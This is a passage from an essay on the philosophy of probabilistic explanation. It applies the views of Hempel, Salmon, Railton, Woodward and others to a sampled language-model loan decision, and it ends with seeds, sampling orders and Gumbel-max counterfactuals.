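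Salmon thought Hempel's model was too lenient as well as too strict. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, so taking the vitamin meets Hempel's conditions for explaining a recovery, even though almost all colds clear up within a week without it. Salmon argued that an explanation must cite statistically relevant facts, meaning facts that make a difference to the probability of the outcome.

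In Salmon's model, we explain why a member of a class A has a feature B, for example why an application got "reject", by dividing A into smaller classes and identifying the one that member belongs to. B must have a different probability in each smaller class. Each smaller class must also be homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the probability of B.

Suppose that half of all applications mention a default and they are otherwise the same. The overall probability of "reject" is 0.40, but it is 0.60 for applications that mention a default and 0.20 for those that don't. Salmon measures how much such a division changes the probabilities by averaging the squared difference between each case's probability and the overall one, then multiplying by 4 so that the result lies between 0 and 1. For "reject", each difference is 0.20, so the score is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. (An equal mixture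 of two-headed and two-tailed coins would score 1, since knowing the coin would determine the outcome of every toss.) "Approve" also scores 0.16, because its probability is 0.30 overall and either 0.10 or 0.50 after the division. "Refer" scores 0. By this measure, the default is equally relevant to approvals and rejections.

A factor can make an outcome more probable without explaining it. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable, for example, but doesn't explain the storm. Salmon excludes the barometer because it doesn't change the storm's probability once we know that atmospheric pressure has dropped over a wide area. Philosophers say that the drop in pressure "screens off" the barometer. Similarly, a phrase such as "repayment plan" might go with rejections only because it tends to accompany defaults. If the mention of the default screens off the phrase, the phrase doesn't belong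 in the explanation.

Salmon does not require an explanation to raise the probability of its outcome. Suppose a game uses two bent pennies equally often, one with a 90 percent chance of heads and the other with a 10 percent chance. A toss lands heads, and we learn that the player used the penny biased towards tails. This information lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1, yet Salmon maintains that it explains the result. Improbable events happen with a definite frequency, this was one of them, and there is nothing more to find out. Salmon calls it "a peculiar prejudice" to think that only probable events have explanations. By the same reasoning, the default belongs in the explanation of "approve".

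The probability needn't even change for the case in question. If the game also includes a fair penny, and that penny produced the heads, the probability of heads is 0.5 before and after we learn which penny it was. Salmon still counts this as an explanation, because the three pennies have different chances of heads, which makes the division into pennies relevant to how tosses land. "Refer" can't be explained in the same way, because its probability is 0.30 in both groups of applications. Salmon would have to explain it by something other than the default.

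### Likely and unlikely results of the same process

*Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference* (Jeffrey 1969) influenced Salmon's view that an explanation is no worse for giving its outcome a low probability. In a passage that Mellor quotes, Jeffrey considers why two tosses of a coin produced at least one head. His explanation is that the process is random, that heads has a probability of ½ on each toss, and that the tosses are independent. If both tosses had landed tails, Jeffrey would have given the same explanation and added only that the improbable had happened. He thought the explanation equally strong in both cases.

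This seems right about a person's understanding of the process. Someone who knows how the loan model arrives at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and how it samples, understands the approvals as well as the rejections. But Mellor finds the view startling, because it implies that smoking explains why a smoker didn't get cancer as well as why one did. He also denies that an account must explain an outcome merely because no better account exists. Jeffrey concedes part of this, since he finds it strained to say we know why a chance outcome occurred unless its probability was extremely high.

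Michael Strevens named the two sides of this dispute. Elitists think only high probabilities explain, while egalitarians think low ones explain just as well. Strevens is a moderate elitist, who accepts that low probabilities explain but thinks high ones explain better. He argues from the history of science that only elitism can explain why physicists accepted certain probabilistic theories.

Woodward reconstructs the reasoning with a coin that may have a 70 percent bias towards heads. Suppose that when a hypothesis explains a result well, that is a reason to believe it. If the bias explained heads and tails equally well, a toss that landed tails would support the hypothesis that the coin is biased towards heads as much as one that landed heads. That is absurd, so the bias must explain heads better.

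*A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* (2022) replies that biology is a better place to test elitism than physics, and that biologists favoured theories that gave outcomes the correct probabilities, whether or not these were high. A larger experiment with Woodward's coin supports this view. If 1,000 tosses produce exactly 700 heads, that is excellent evidence of a 70 percent bias, although a coin with that bias would produce exactly 700 heads less than 3 percent of the time. The evidence is strong because the result is far less probable under other hypotheses, such as that the coin is fair, in which case it would occur less than once in 10³⁶ attempts.

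Woodward thinks both sides are wrong to tie evidence to explanation, because statisticians test hypotheses without asking what explains what. Whether or not he is right in general, the argument from evidence matters little for a language model that reports its probabilities. The loan model computed a probability of 0.60 for "reject", and anyone with access can read that number rather than infer it from a run of answers. People who know the probability exactly can still disagree about whether it explains the answer.

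### The loan answers under each requirement

The table applies the requirements to the application that mentions a default. The two rows that refer to the default cover whether it explains the answer. The other rows cover whether the whole application and the model's probabilities explain the answer.

| Requirement | "reject" (0.60) | "refer" (0.30) | "approve" (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer must be certain | no | no | no |
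| Its probability must be close to 1 (Hempel) | no | no | no |
| Its probability must exceed ½ (Mellor) | yes | no | no |
| The default must raise its probability | yes | no | no |
| The default must change its probability (Salmon) | yes | no | yes |
| Its probability need only be correct (Jeffrey) | yes | yes | yes |

If an explanation has to show why nothing else could have happened, it is plausible that none of the model's answers can be explained. Hempel's requirement that an explanation make its outcome highly probable is harder to defend than the certainty requirement. If the probability of "reject" rose to 0.99, Hempel would count that answer as explained, even though the model could still have drawn another one. If a 1 percent chance of a different answer is acceptable, it isn't obvious why a 40 percent chance is too high.

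Mellor's requirement agrees here with the requirement that the default raise the probability, but only by coincidence. At temperature 2, the default raises the probability of "reject" from about 0.26 to 0.47, so it still meets the second requirement but fails Mellor's, because the probability is below ½. Mellor could fairly say that a higher temperature leaves more to chance and so less to explain. But an applicant who wants to know whether the default counted against them needs to know whether it raised the probability of rejection, not whether that probability exceeds ½.

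Salmon's "yes" for "approve" sounds wrong because people take it to mean that the model approved the loan because of the default. Salmon means only that a full list of what bears on the approval includes the default, which is true. But an attribution report that lists the default without showing whether it counted for or against approval would read the same for an approval as for a rejection.

The model's probabilities explain "refer" only on Jeffrey's view. That view is also the least informative, since an applicant who got "refer" would receive the same explanation as one who got "reject". Strevens would accept all three explanations but rank them by probability, so "reject" would have the best one. This ranking matches most people's intuitions but adds nothing to the three probabilities.

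### Guarantees and thresholds in computer science

Computer scientists have faced the same choice when designing programs that explain their conclusions. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 2013) starts from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's definition, in which X explains E if learning X would have made E more probable to someone who didn't yet know that E was true, provided they didn't already know X.

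As it stands, this definition allows "David has the flu and the coin landed heads" to explain why David has the flu. Chajewska and Halpern therefore require an explanation to cite causes of E, along with as much of the causal mechanism as the listener doesn't know. They don't make a rise in probability part of the definition. Instead they use it to compare explanations, by what they call explanatory power:

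EP(X, E) = Pr(E | X) / Pr(E)

Both probabilities are those of someone who hasn't yet learned that E is true. Chajewska and Halpern rank one explanation above another only if its explanatory power and its prior probability are both at least as high. In their example, a bag holds 99 coins with a 90 percent chance of heads and one with a 90 percent chance of tails. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it, and it lands tails. The tails-biased coin has an explanatory power of about 8.3, but the chance of picking it was only 1 percent. A heads-biased coin had a 99 percent chance of being picked, but its explanatory power is about 0.93, which means it makes tails slightly less probable. Neither explanation ranks above the other, so the user has to decide whether explanatory power or prior probability matters more.

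For someone who thinks a loan application is as likely to mention a default as not, the mention has an explanatory power of 1.5 for "reject", 1 for "refer" and about 0.33 for "approve". An applicant who already knows that the default is on file learns nothing from being told about it, but might still learn something from an account of how the model uses it.

All the probabilities in this definition represent uncertainty about the state of the world. Which coin came out of the bag and how it landed are both treated as facts missing from the system's information. That suits a medical program for reasoning about a patient's hidden disease, but it doesn't distinguish a fact that someone could look up in the application from a draw whose result the application doesn't determine.

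Work on classifiers, programs that assign a label to each input, is closer to the deductive model. A sufficient reason for a label is a minimal set of input features that guarantees that label, whatever values the other features take. For example, suppose a classifier with no randomness rejects anyone who has a past default and also has either a low income or a short employment history. For an applicant with all three, the default and the low income together are a sufficient reason for rejection, as are the default and the short employment history, but the default alone is not.

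Complete guarantees often require long lists of features, so researchers also use guarantees that only have to hold with a minimum probability. The Anchors method looks for a simple rule under which the label stays the same with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.95, when the other features vary at random. Probabilistic sufficient reasons relax the guarantee in a similar way. If low income and short employment each occur independently in half of all applicants, the default alone leads to rejection 75 percent of the time, so it would pass a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.95.

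The missing 25 percent comes entirely from features that the explanation leaves open. This applicant has a low income, and once we hold that fixed too, the classifier rejects every time. The stochastic loan model outputs "reject" only 60 percent of the time even when we hold every word of the application fixed. A search with a threshold of 0.95 would therefore find no explanation of the sampled answer, even if it could cite the entire prompt.

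Lowering the threshold would produce explanations, but their probabilities would be ambiguous. If applications with a default get "reject" 60 percent of the time, the model might reject the same six in ten every time and never the others, or it might give each one a 60 percent chance of rejection. In the first case, but not the second, a closer look at the application would reveal why this applicant was among those rejected.

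## Whether the outcome is explained or only its chance

Suppose the loan model really gives one applicant a 60 percent chance of rejection. Nothing further in the application could then show why the model drew "reject" this time, but an investigator could still learn everything about how the 60 percent arose. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, argued that this knowledge, together with the fact that the outcome occurred, explains the outcome. Woodward thinks this knowledge explains only the 60 percent chance.

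### Railton's four steps

Hempel used deduction to explain outcomes that were certain to happen and a different kind of argument to explain outcomes that were only probable. Railton used deduction for both, but for probable outcomes he deduced the chance of the event instead of the event itself. His example is a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle during a short interval.

1. Derive a probabilistic law from theory. The alpha particle has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, and the barrier around the nucleus is 24.2 million electronvolts high. In classical physics the particle could never get out. The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gives it a small probability of being outside. With some simplifying assumptions about the nucleus, this yields a decay constant λ. Every uranium-238 nucleus then has a probability of 1 − exp(−λt) of emitting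 an alpha particle in any interval of length t, unless outside radiation disturbs it.
2. State the conditions. This was a uranium-238 nucleus, and no radiation disturbed it.
3. Deduce the chance. This nucleus had that probability of decaying in that interval. Such nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so for an interval of one minute the probability is about 3 in 10¹⁶.
4. Add, in parentheses, that the nucleus did decay.

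The first three steps are an ordinary valid deduction. The fourth, which Railton calls a "parenthetic addendum", doesn't follow from them and only reports the outcome.

Railton thought the law in the first step had to be derived from theory, because the derivation describes the mechanism. A true law isn't enough by itself: we can deduce from a fall in atmospheric pressure that the weather will turn bad, and the pressure is even a cause of the weather, but we still don't know how the pressure changes the weather.

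The law must also be true of this particular nucleus, not just accurate on average. Railton imagines that uranium nuclei come in two hidden kinds, each with its own decay rate. A single rate for the mixture would predict the decays in a large sample very well, but no nucleus would have that rate, so an explanation citing it would be false. Railton can therefore replace Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity, which depends on what the explainer knows, with the requirement that the premises be true.

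### The four steps for one loan answer

The same scheme fits a rejection by the loan model:

1. Any system that samples from its logits at temperature T outputs each token with the probability that the softmax formula gives.
2. The temperature was 1, and from this application the network computed logits whose exponentials are 6, 3 and 1.
3. So the chance of "reject" was 6/10, or 0.60.
4. (And the model drew "reject".)

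The softmax rule serves as the law here, though it describes how some software works and isn't a law of nature. It also contains nothing about loans. Someone could instead use a more specific generalisation, such as "whenever this network receives this application at temperature 1, it has a 0.60 chance of drawing 'reject'". Railton would deny that this is a universal law, because it depends on particular facts, namely the network's weights. He would call it at best a "local" law, like the statement that all Neanderthals lived in the late Pleistocene. The label seems to matter little, since the generalisation is true and the network's arithmetic supplies the mechanism behind it.

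The premise "Applications that mention a default have a 0.60 chance of rejection" is much riskier, because 0.60 might be an average that is correct for none of them, just as a single decay rate for two kinds of uranium is correct for neither. An attribution shows that the default raised the chance from 0.20 to 0.60. This is not a law, and it is only a small part of how the network arrived at the logits in step 2.

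Railton restricts his model to genuinely indeterministic processes, and whether a sampler is one is a separate question. In *A Metaphysically Neutral Theory of Singular Scientific Explanation*, Cuffaro (2008) proposes keeping the essentials of Railton's model without its commitment to propensities, which are physical tendencies of various strengths. Cuffaro argues that an account of explanation shouldn't force anyone to take sides on what probabilities are. This change makes the four steps easier to apply to software.

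### Where the deduction stops

The obvious objection is that the deduction derives only the chance of decay. Step 4 states that the atom decayed, but this isn't derived from anything. Woodward makes the strongest form of the objection, claiming that no outcome, however probable, has a statistical explanation. On this view, quantum mechanics explains why a uranium atom has a certain chance of decaying, but not why a particular atom decayed.

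Woodward's main argument is that to explain something is to show what it depends on, so that we can tell how it would have been different if something else had been. Probabilities pass this test easily. For a particle of mass m and energy E that meets a barrier of height V(x) between −a and a, the probability of getting through is approximately

P = exp(−2 ∫ √(2m(V(x) − E)) / ħ dx)

where the integral runs across the barrier and ħ is a constant of nature. The formula shows what the probability depends on. If the barrier has the same height all the way across, for example, doubling its width squares the probability, turning 0.1 into 0.01.

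The particle's actual passage through the barrier fails the test, because the particle might still have passed through if the probability had been different. Likewise, the loan model might still have drawn "reject" if the chance of "reject" had been 0.20, and it might not have if the chance had been 0.95.

Woodward argues against the weaker requirement that the outcome merely might not have happened if the chance had been different. Suppose an atom decays in Los Angeles on a day when it is sunny in Shanghai. If it had been cloudy in Shanghai, the atom might not have decayed, but nobody would explain the decay by the sunshine.

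A better proposal is that a factor explains an outcome if the outcome's chance would have been different without it. The weather in Shanghai fails this test because it doesn't affect the atom's chance of decaying, but the default passes it for "reject". Woodward answers that such a factor explains only the chance, because the chance is what depends on it. He gives the example of a fair coin that lies heads up on a table and that nobody has tossed. If someone had tossed it, the chance of heads would have been different, but according to Woodward the lack of a toss doesn't explain why the coin is heads up. This example is less convincing than the rest of his argument, because the lack of a toss does help explain why the coin is *still* heads up.

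Woodward also makes no exception for large numbers. If the lender runs the same application a thousand times, there is about a 95 percent chance of between 570 and 630 rejections. This probability is still below 1, so on Woodward's view the 0.60 does not explain why the lender got roughly 600. Anyone who thinks that a 95 percent chance explains the total has to accept that a 95 percent chance would explain a single rejection too.

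Finally, Woodward argues that nothing in science depends on the claim that probabilities explain outcomes. Two physicists could agree on every probability and what it depends on, but disagree about whether any individual decay has an explanation. They would still rate every theory the same way, provided neither preferred high probabilities to low ones. This is a fair point, but scientific practice doesn't depend on denying the claim either.

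### Railton's reply

Railton anticipated the objection and accepted that his four steps don't show why the nucleus had to decay, or why anyone should have expected it to, because the decay was neither necessary nor likely. In his view, the steps explain why the decay "improbably took place", which is how it did take place. He says that anyone who wants a sufficient reason why one possibility came about instead of another is asking for "chances without chance".

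He also rejects the assumption that an explanation must be an argument with the event as its conclusion. An explanation is an account of how something came about, and a complete account of a chance event has to include the fact that the event happened. Steps 1 to 3 alone explain the probability of a decay, and adding step 4 makes them an explanation of the decay itself.

Railton supports this by pointing out that step 4 lets us go on to explain later events. If a nucleus decays near a photographic plate, the alpha particle may leave a mark. From the chance of decay we could deduce only a minute chance of a mark, but from the decay itself we can begin to explain the mark. In the same way, an explanation of the letter refusing the loan has to start from the fact that the model drew "reject". We therefore need the draw to explain what came after it, but this doesn't show that anyone has explained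 the draw. An unexplained event can still explain later ones, as an explosion of unknown cause explains broken windows.

Railton's argument from a wheel of fortune is better. The wheel has 99 red stops and one black one, and Hempel would say that we can explain why it stops on red but not why it stops on black. But to stop on red, the wheel must stop at a particular red stop, and each of those is as improbable as the black one. It would be odd if we could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped at any particular red stop. Railton concludes that we can explain all the results equally well, and Jeffrey thought the same of the probable and improbable results of a random process. Woodward could accept the argument and conclude instead that we can't explain any of the results.

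Railton and Woodward would give a rejected applicant the same facts about the model. Both would also say there was nothing more to find out about why the draw went as it did, Railton because he thinks the explanation is complete and Woodward because he thinks there isn't one. Most applicants would care less about which philosopher is right than about whether the default was to blame, and they can't learn whether it was from the number 0.60 or the fact of the draw.

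### Because of the default, despite the default

In *Scientific Explanation*, Humphreys leaves the probability out of an explanation and cites only causes. Untreated bubonic plague kills between 50 and 90 percent of people who catch it, and the antibiotic tetracycline cuts this to between 5 and 10 percent. Suppose Albert catches the plague, takes tetracycline and dies. He died *because of* the plague and *despite* the tetracycline, and it would be absurd to say that he died because of both.

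Humphreys calls the plague a contributing cause, which raises the chance of the outcome, and the tetracycline a counteracting cause, which lowers it. Only contributing causes explain the outcome, which occurs despite the counteracting ones. If we can't name any contributing cause, we have no explanation, even if we can list causes that made the outcome less likely.

Humphreys argues in *Aleatory Explanations Expanded* that explanations never need numerical probabilities. His example "because of the plague, despite the tetracycline" contains none. One of his reasons is that a true probability has to take account of everything relevant. A heavy smoker's chance of lung cancer might depend very slightly on cosmic radiation from Alpha Centauri, a trait inherited from a great-great-grandfather, and particles from a smokestack in Salem, Oregon. If we leave out any of these, the probability is wrong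 and an explanation that relies on it is false, whereas "because he smoked" is still true. His other reason is that once we have listed every cause, the probability adds only a remainder of pure chance, which explains nothing.

The first reason doesn't apply directly to a language model, because the model computes the exact probability. But attributions are nearly always partial, so people who use them should welcome an account that allows partial explanations to be true.

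Humphreys's wording also covers the approvals. If the loan model draws "reject", it rejects the loan because of the default. If it draws "approve" and the applicant's steady income had raised the chance of approval, it approves the loan because of the income, despite the default.

Explaining an outcome differs from explaining its chance. If a room's temperature rises by 5 degrees while a heater and an air conditioner are both running, Humphreys says that it rose because of the heater, despite the air conditioner. But it rose by *exactly* 5 degrees because of both. Similarly, the model approved the loan despite the default, but the chance of approval was exactly 0.10 because of the default, the income and every other factor that affected it. So a report that lists "because of the default" for an approved loan explains the chance of approval, even if it is labelled as an explanation of the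 approval.

The account's first weakness is that Humphreys requires a cause to work in the same direction whatever else is going on. If a factor doesn't, the real cause is that factor combined with another. In the loan example, the default raises the chance of "reject" at every temperature, so it still counts as a cause when the temperature changes. But if the lender added an instruction to favour applicants who disclose past defaults, mentioning a default might lower the chance of rejection. By Humphreys's standard, the default would then no longer count, by itself, as a cause of rejection even in the original case. One sentence in a prompt can often reverse the effect of another, so this rule would leave very few causes in language models. It seems more sensible to require a consistent effect across the applications the lender normally receives, although somebody then has to decide which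 applications are normal.

The second weakness is more serious. Humphreys himself says that the direct effect of a contributing cause is to increase a chance, which he compares to raising a voltage to increase a current. Woodward's objection then applies again. We have explained why the chance of rejection rose from 0.20 to 0.60, but we need a further reason to say that the rejection itself happened because of the default.

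### Causes that don't guarantee their effects

In her 1971 lecture *Causality and Determination* (reprinted in Sosa and Tooley, *Causation*, 1993), Elizabeth Anscombe opposed the assumption that if an effect occurs in one case and not in an apparently similar one, there must be a relevant difference between the cases. Critics of attribution rely on this assumption when they object that both rejected and approved applications mention the same default.

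Suppose you have had only one contact with someone who has a contagious disease, and you then come down with it. You conclude that you caught it from that person, though a doctor could only have said "maybe" if you had asked beforehand whether you would catch it. Some full set of conditions may have made the infection certain. Anscombe argues that we can understand what "caught it from" means without knowing whether there was one, so certainty can't be part of the meaning. She thinks the core of causation is that effects "derive from, arise out of, come of, their causes", as a child comes from its parents. If a cause also makes its effect necessary, that is an additional fact.

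Anscombe borrows an example from the physicist Richard Feynman. Someone connects a bomb to a Geiger counter and places the counter near radioactive material, so that the bomb goes off if the counter reaches a certain reading. Whether it will go off is not just unknown but undetermined in advance. If it does go off, though, there is no doubt about the cause. Anscombe calls this a non-necessitating cause, a cause that can fail to have its effect even though nothing interferes. Untreated rabies, by contrast, is a necessitating cause of death.

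The loan model is much like the bomb. A continuous process leads from the application to the logits, then to the draw, and then to the word on the screen. The model's processing of the whole application produces the answer in Anscombe's sense, whichever answer it is, and could have produced another without anything going wrong. She would not expect the applications in the runs that ended in "reject" to differ from those in the runs that ended in "approve".

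It takes more for one sentence of the prompt to produce the answer. Anscombe's patient had only one contact, but an applicant with a default is more like a patient who met two infectious people, since the rest of the application could have led to a rejection by itself. With a disease, there is usually a further fact about whose germs caused the infection. For the default to have produced this rejection, there would have to be a similar fact about this run. The default's effect on the logits isn't enough, because it was exactly the same on the runs that ended in "approve".

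Anscombe and Woodward disagree about what that further fact would have to establish. The physicist Max Born had explained causation as the dependence of an effect on its cause. Anscombe objected that something else might have produced the effect if the actual cause had been absent. So she could say that the default produced a rejection that would have happened anyway. Woodward would say that the default explained the rejection only if it made a difference to whether the rejection occurred.

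### Two spells

Raising the chance of an event is not enough to produce it. Schaffer (2000), in *Overlappings*, shows this with an example. Merlin casts a spell with a 0.5 chance of turning the king and the prince into frogs. Morgana independently casts one with a 0.5 chance of turning the prince and the queen into frogs. The king and the prince become frogs, but the queen does not, so Morgana's spell failed even though it had raised the prince's chance of becoming a frog.

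Morgana's spell failed, since it would have changed the queen as well. So it didn't cause the prince to become a frog. Yet it raised the chance that he would from 0.5 to 0.75, and it did so directly, with no intermediate steps that could have failed.

In Schaffer's physical version, a box holds an atom of uranium-238 and an atom of radium-226. Later the box contains an alpha particle, an atom of thorium-234 and the same atom of radium. Uranium turns into thorium when it emits an alpha particle, and radium turns into radon, so the particle came from the uranium. The radium had made an alpha particle in the box more likely, but it did not help produce this one.

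In both versions, a side effect reveals which cause was at work. Schaffer contrasts them with a simpler case in which both spells are aimed at the prince alone. If he becomes a frog, the philosopher Michael Tooley thinks there could still be a fact about which spell did it, even though nothing else in the world would be different if it had been the other. Christopher Hitchcock suggests that both spells contribute to a single "probability pool" for the prince's transformation, and that there is no further fact about which one turned him into a frog. Schaffer also rejects Tooley's extra fact. His own cases don't need one, because what happens to the king and the queen settles which spell worked.

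### Two samplers

A sampler can be built like either tale. The loan model, as described so far, is a direct sampler, which computes 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and draws an answer. Now imagine a two-stage sampler that first picks a reason at random. If the application mentions a default, it picks the default 80 percent of the time and the rest of the application 20 percent of the time. When it picks the default, it draws "reject" with probability 0.70 and "refer" with probability 0.30. When it picks the rest, it ignores the default and uses the probabilities for an application without one, which are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. On average, a thousand runs come out like this:

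| Reason picked | "reject" | "refer" | "approve" | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The default | 560 | 240 | 0 | 800 |
| The rest of the application | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
| Either | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |

The totals match the direct sampler's. If applications without a default always go through the second row's probabilities, the two samplers match on those too, and nobody could tell them apart from their answers.

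With the two-stage sampler, however, there is a fact about which reason was used on each run. The default played no part in 40 of the 600 rejections, like Morgana's spell, although before the sampler picked a reason it had raised the chance of those rejections just as it had for the other 560. In 240 of the referrals, by contrast, the sampler did use the default, but an attribution that measures changes in probability would give the default a score of zero for every one.

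A defender of probability-raising has a good answer to the 40 rejections, though it isn't available for Schaffer's spells. The two-stage sampler has an intermediate step, so the defender can use the chance of rejection after that step, which is 0.70 if the sampler has picked the default and 0.20 if it hasn't. Schaffer describes a similar treatment of older examples. In one, Hoover is ready to shoot Kennedy but holds fire when he sees that Oswald is about to shoot. Hoover's presence raised the chance of Kennedy's death, but the process leading from Hoover to the death stopped before it was complete.

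The direct sampler has no step at which a route could be interrupted. It combines everything in the application into one set of logits and then makes one draw. This fits Hitchcock's pool even better than the two spells do, since the spells were separate attempts. If some of the direct sampler's rejections came from the default and others from the rest of the application, two runs could be identical in every number and every event and still differ in their cause. We have no good reason to believe this about a computer program.

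So there is a fact about which reason was at work only for the second sampler. The default did contribute to the chance of all 600 of the direct sampler's rejections. But none of them happened because of the default rather than the rest of the application, and better attribution methods wouldn't change that.

Even for the two-stage sampler, knowing the reason wouldn't satisfy Woodward. The sampler picked the default by chance, and even then it had a 30 percent chance of answering "refer". Of the 560 applications that the default led the sampler to reject, about 112 would get "reject" again if we removed the default and drew new answers. So Anscombe can say that the default produced all 560 rejections, but Woodward can't say that they all depended on it.

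A language model that answers with a single token is a direct sampler. One that writes out its reasoning before it answers looks more like the two-stage kind, because it samples the text of a reason first. But unlike the two-stage sampler, which ignores the default after picking another reason, a language model processes the whole prompt again for every token. It could write a sentence about the applicant's low income while the default still raised the probability of "reject". To find out, an investigator would have to check whether the default still changes that probability once the sentence about income is in place.

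## What the random draw contributes

The numbers behind a language model's random draw usually come from a deterministic algorithm. Someone who knew everything about the computer could therefore predict that the loan model would answer "reject", so an explanation that guarantees the answer does exist. Knowing the numbers also lets us ask what the model would have answered for a different application with the same numbers.

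### How a seed fixes the answer

A pseudo-random number generator keeps an internal state, typically a list of integers. To produce a number, the generator applies fixed rules to the state and then updates it. A starting value called the seed sets the first state, so the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers. Programs may take the seed from the computer's clock, another program or a developer's input. PyTorch, a software library for running neural networks, lets developers pass their own generator to its sampling function.

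Suppose the loan model's sampler arranges the answers along a line from 0 to 1 in the order "reject", "refer", "approve". When the default is mentioned, "reject" covers 0 to 0.60, "refer" covers 0.60 to 0.90, and "approve" covers the rest. If the generator returns 0.37, the model has to answer "reject". The application, the weights, the temperature, the seed and the exact arithmetic together rule out any other answer.

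The seed is enough to reproduce an output only if the software uses the random numbers in the same way each time. In the PyTorch forum thread *Odd result using multinomial num_samples 1 vs larger sizes*, a developer shows that requests for up to 15 random numbers give matching values, while larger requests give different ones, probably because the software switches to another routine. Restarting a model partway through a reply causes a similar problem, as Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) note in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. If the original seed is reused, the generator starts again from its first number, so the number that was used for the reply's first token is now used for a later one.

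When all of this stays the same, the answer passes the test that Woodward used against statistical explanations of outcomes, because it depends on the number the generator returned. If the generator had returned 0.95, the model would have drawn "approve".

### Whether a deterministic program involves chance

If the full list of facts guarantees "reject", the statement that the default raised that output's probability from 0.20 to 0.60 seems to be only part of the real explanation. So does a complete account of how the network computed 0.60. On this view, the probability only measures our ignorance of the randomly drawn number, 0.37. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) similarly interpret the probabilities they use to predict the effects of actions as uncertainty about conditions that are fixed but unknown. They make an exception for quantum mechanics, where the indeterminism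 is intrinsic.

Philosophers disagree about whether a deterministic system can involve chances other than 0 and 1. David Lewis thought it couldn't. He held that the chance of an event at a given time depends on the laws of nature and the whole history of the world up to then. If these already settle that the generator will return 0.37, the chance of "reject" was already 1, and 0.60 is only how confident someone who hadn't seen the number should be in that output. Railton required genuine chance for probabilistic explanation, so he would also have to exclude the sampler.

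Others think this discards too many of the probabilities that scientists rely on. Barry Loewer defends objective chances in deterministic physics, where statistical mechanics uses probabilities to explain why ice melts in warm water. Christian List and Marcus Pivato hold that chance depends on the level of description. A coin's exact position and speed may determine how it lands, but if we describe the event only as the toss of a fair coin, both results are possible and each has a chance of ½.

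The second view fits the loan model better. The network computes the 0.60, so it isn't anybody's opinion, and a good random number generator returns numbers below 0.60 about 60 percent of the time whatever the application contains. Learning that the generator returned 0.37 doesn't show that 0.60 was a mistake. But even if 0.60 is a real chance, the number drawn is still relevant to what happened. An explanation that omits it is still non-necessitating, and whether that matters depends on what the person asking wants to know.

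Beckers argues that explanations should leave out the random number. Beckers contrasts a literal interpretation of a language model, which includes the generator and its seed, with an idealized one, in which the token is a random variable with the probabilities the network computed. Suppose a model takes its seed from the clock, someone prompts it on Tuesday, and we ask what it would most likely have replied to a different prompt. On the literal interpretation, the answer can change if we add "and if it had been Wednesday". Beckers considers the day irrelevant and concludes that the literal interpretation is useful only for one exact implementation. Computer scientists also usually leave out the source of randomness when they define what a probabilistic program means.

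This is a good reason to ignore seeds when describing how the model treats defaults, but a weaker one when explaining a single rejection. If a lottery machine had started a second later, someone else would have won, so the starting time is irrelevant only to people who want to know how the lottery works. The lender likewise wants to know how the model works, but the rejected applicant wants to know why they were rejected. The seed is relevant to that question, although knowing it wouldn't help them with another application.

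### The same number without the default

Once we know that the number was 0.37, we can work out what the model would have produced without the default. "Reject" would then cover the line only from 0 to 0.20, "refer" from 0.20 to 0.50 and "approve" from 0.50 to 1, so 0.37 would give "refer". This is a fixed-noise counterfactual, meaning what the model would have produced from a changed input with the same random numbers. It seems to show that the default made the difference on this run.

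Now suppose the sampler lays out the answers in the order "refer", "reject", "approve". With the default, "reject" covers 0.30 to 0.90, so 0.37 still gives "reject". Without the default, "reject" covers 0.30 to 0.50, so 0.37 gives "reject" again. The application, the probabilities, the random number and the answer are the same as before, but this time the default made no difference to the answer. In a real model, the order might be that of the tokens in the vocabulary, which has nothing to do with loans.

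This way of drawing from a line is called inverse-transform sampling. If we know that the model drew "reject" but not which number it used, we have to consider every number that would have given that answer. In the first order, these are the numbers from 0 to 0.60, all equally likely. Without the default, they divide as follows:

- 0 to 0.20 gives "reject", which is 0.20/0.60 = 1/3 of them.
- 0.20 to 0.50 gives "refer", which is 0.30/0.60 = 1/2.
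- 0.50 to 0.60 gives "approve", which is 0.10/0.60 = 1/6.

In the second order, the possible numbers run from 0.30 to 0.90. Without the default, those below 0.50, again 1/3 of them, give "reject", the other 2/3 give "approve", and none give "refer".

For an application that got "refer", the two orders give opposite answers about whether the default made a difference. In the first order, the number drawn was between 0.60 and 0.90, and all of that range gives "approve" without the default. In the second, it was between 0 and 0.30, which gives "refer" with or without the default. Removing the default would therefore certainly have changed the answer under the first sampler and certainly not under the second, even though both samplers give each answer the same probability.

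### Gumbel noise

Two research groups, Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, avoid the arbitrary order by giving each token its own random number. Their method, known as Gumbel-max, has three steps:

1. For each token, draw a number u between 0 and 1 and convert it to g = −log(−log u). Numbers produced this way follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
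2. Add g to the token's logit.
3. Output the token with the highest total.

The method adds independent Gumbel noise, g, to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. To generate a counterfactual, the researchers keep the same values of g, compute new logits from the changed text, and again pick the token with the highest total.

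In the loan example, the exponentials of the logits are 6, 3 and 1 with the default and 2, 3 and 5 without it. We can treat these as weights, because an answer's chance of having the highest total is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. Removing the default lowers the weight of "reject", raises that of "approve" and leaves "refer" at 3. With the noise fixed, the counterfactual answers follow from that:

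- "Approve" gains on both of the other answers, so any run that gave "approve" would still give it.
- "Reject" loses ground to both, so no run that gave another answer would switch to "reject". Its entire 0.20 chance without the default must come from runs that gave "reject" before, and 0.20/0.60 = 1/3.
- "Refer" has the highest total both times if it beats "reject" at a weight of 6 and "approve" at a weight of 5, since these are the higher of their two weights. The chance of this is 3/(3 + 6 + 5) = 3/14. Dividing by the 0.30 chance of "refer" gives 5/7. The other 2/7 of referrals become approvals.
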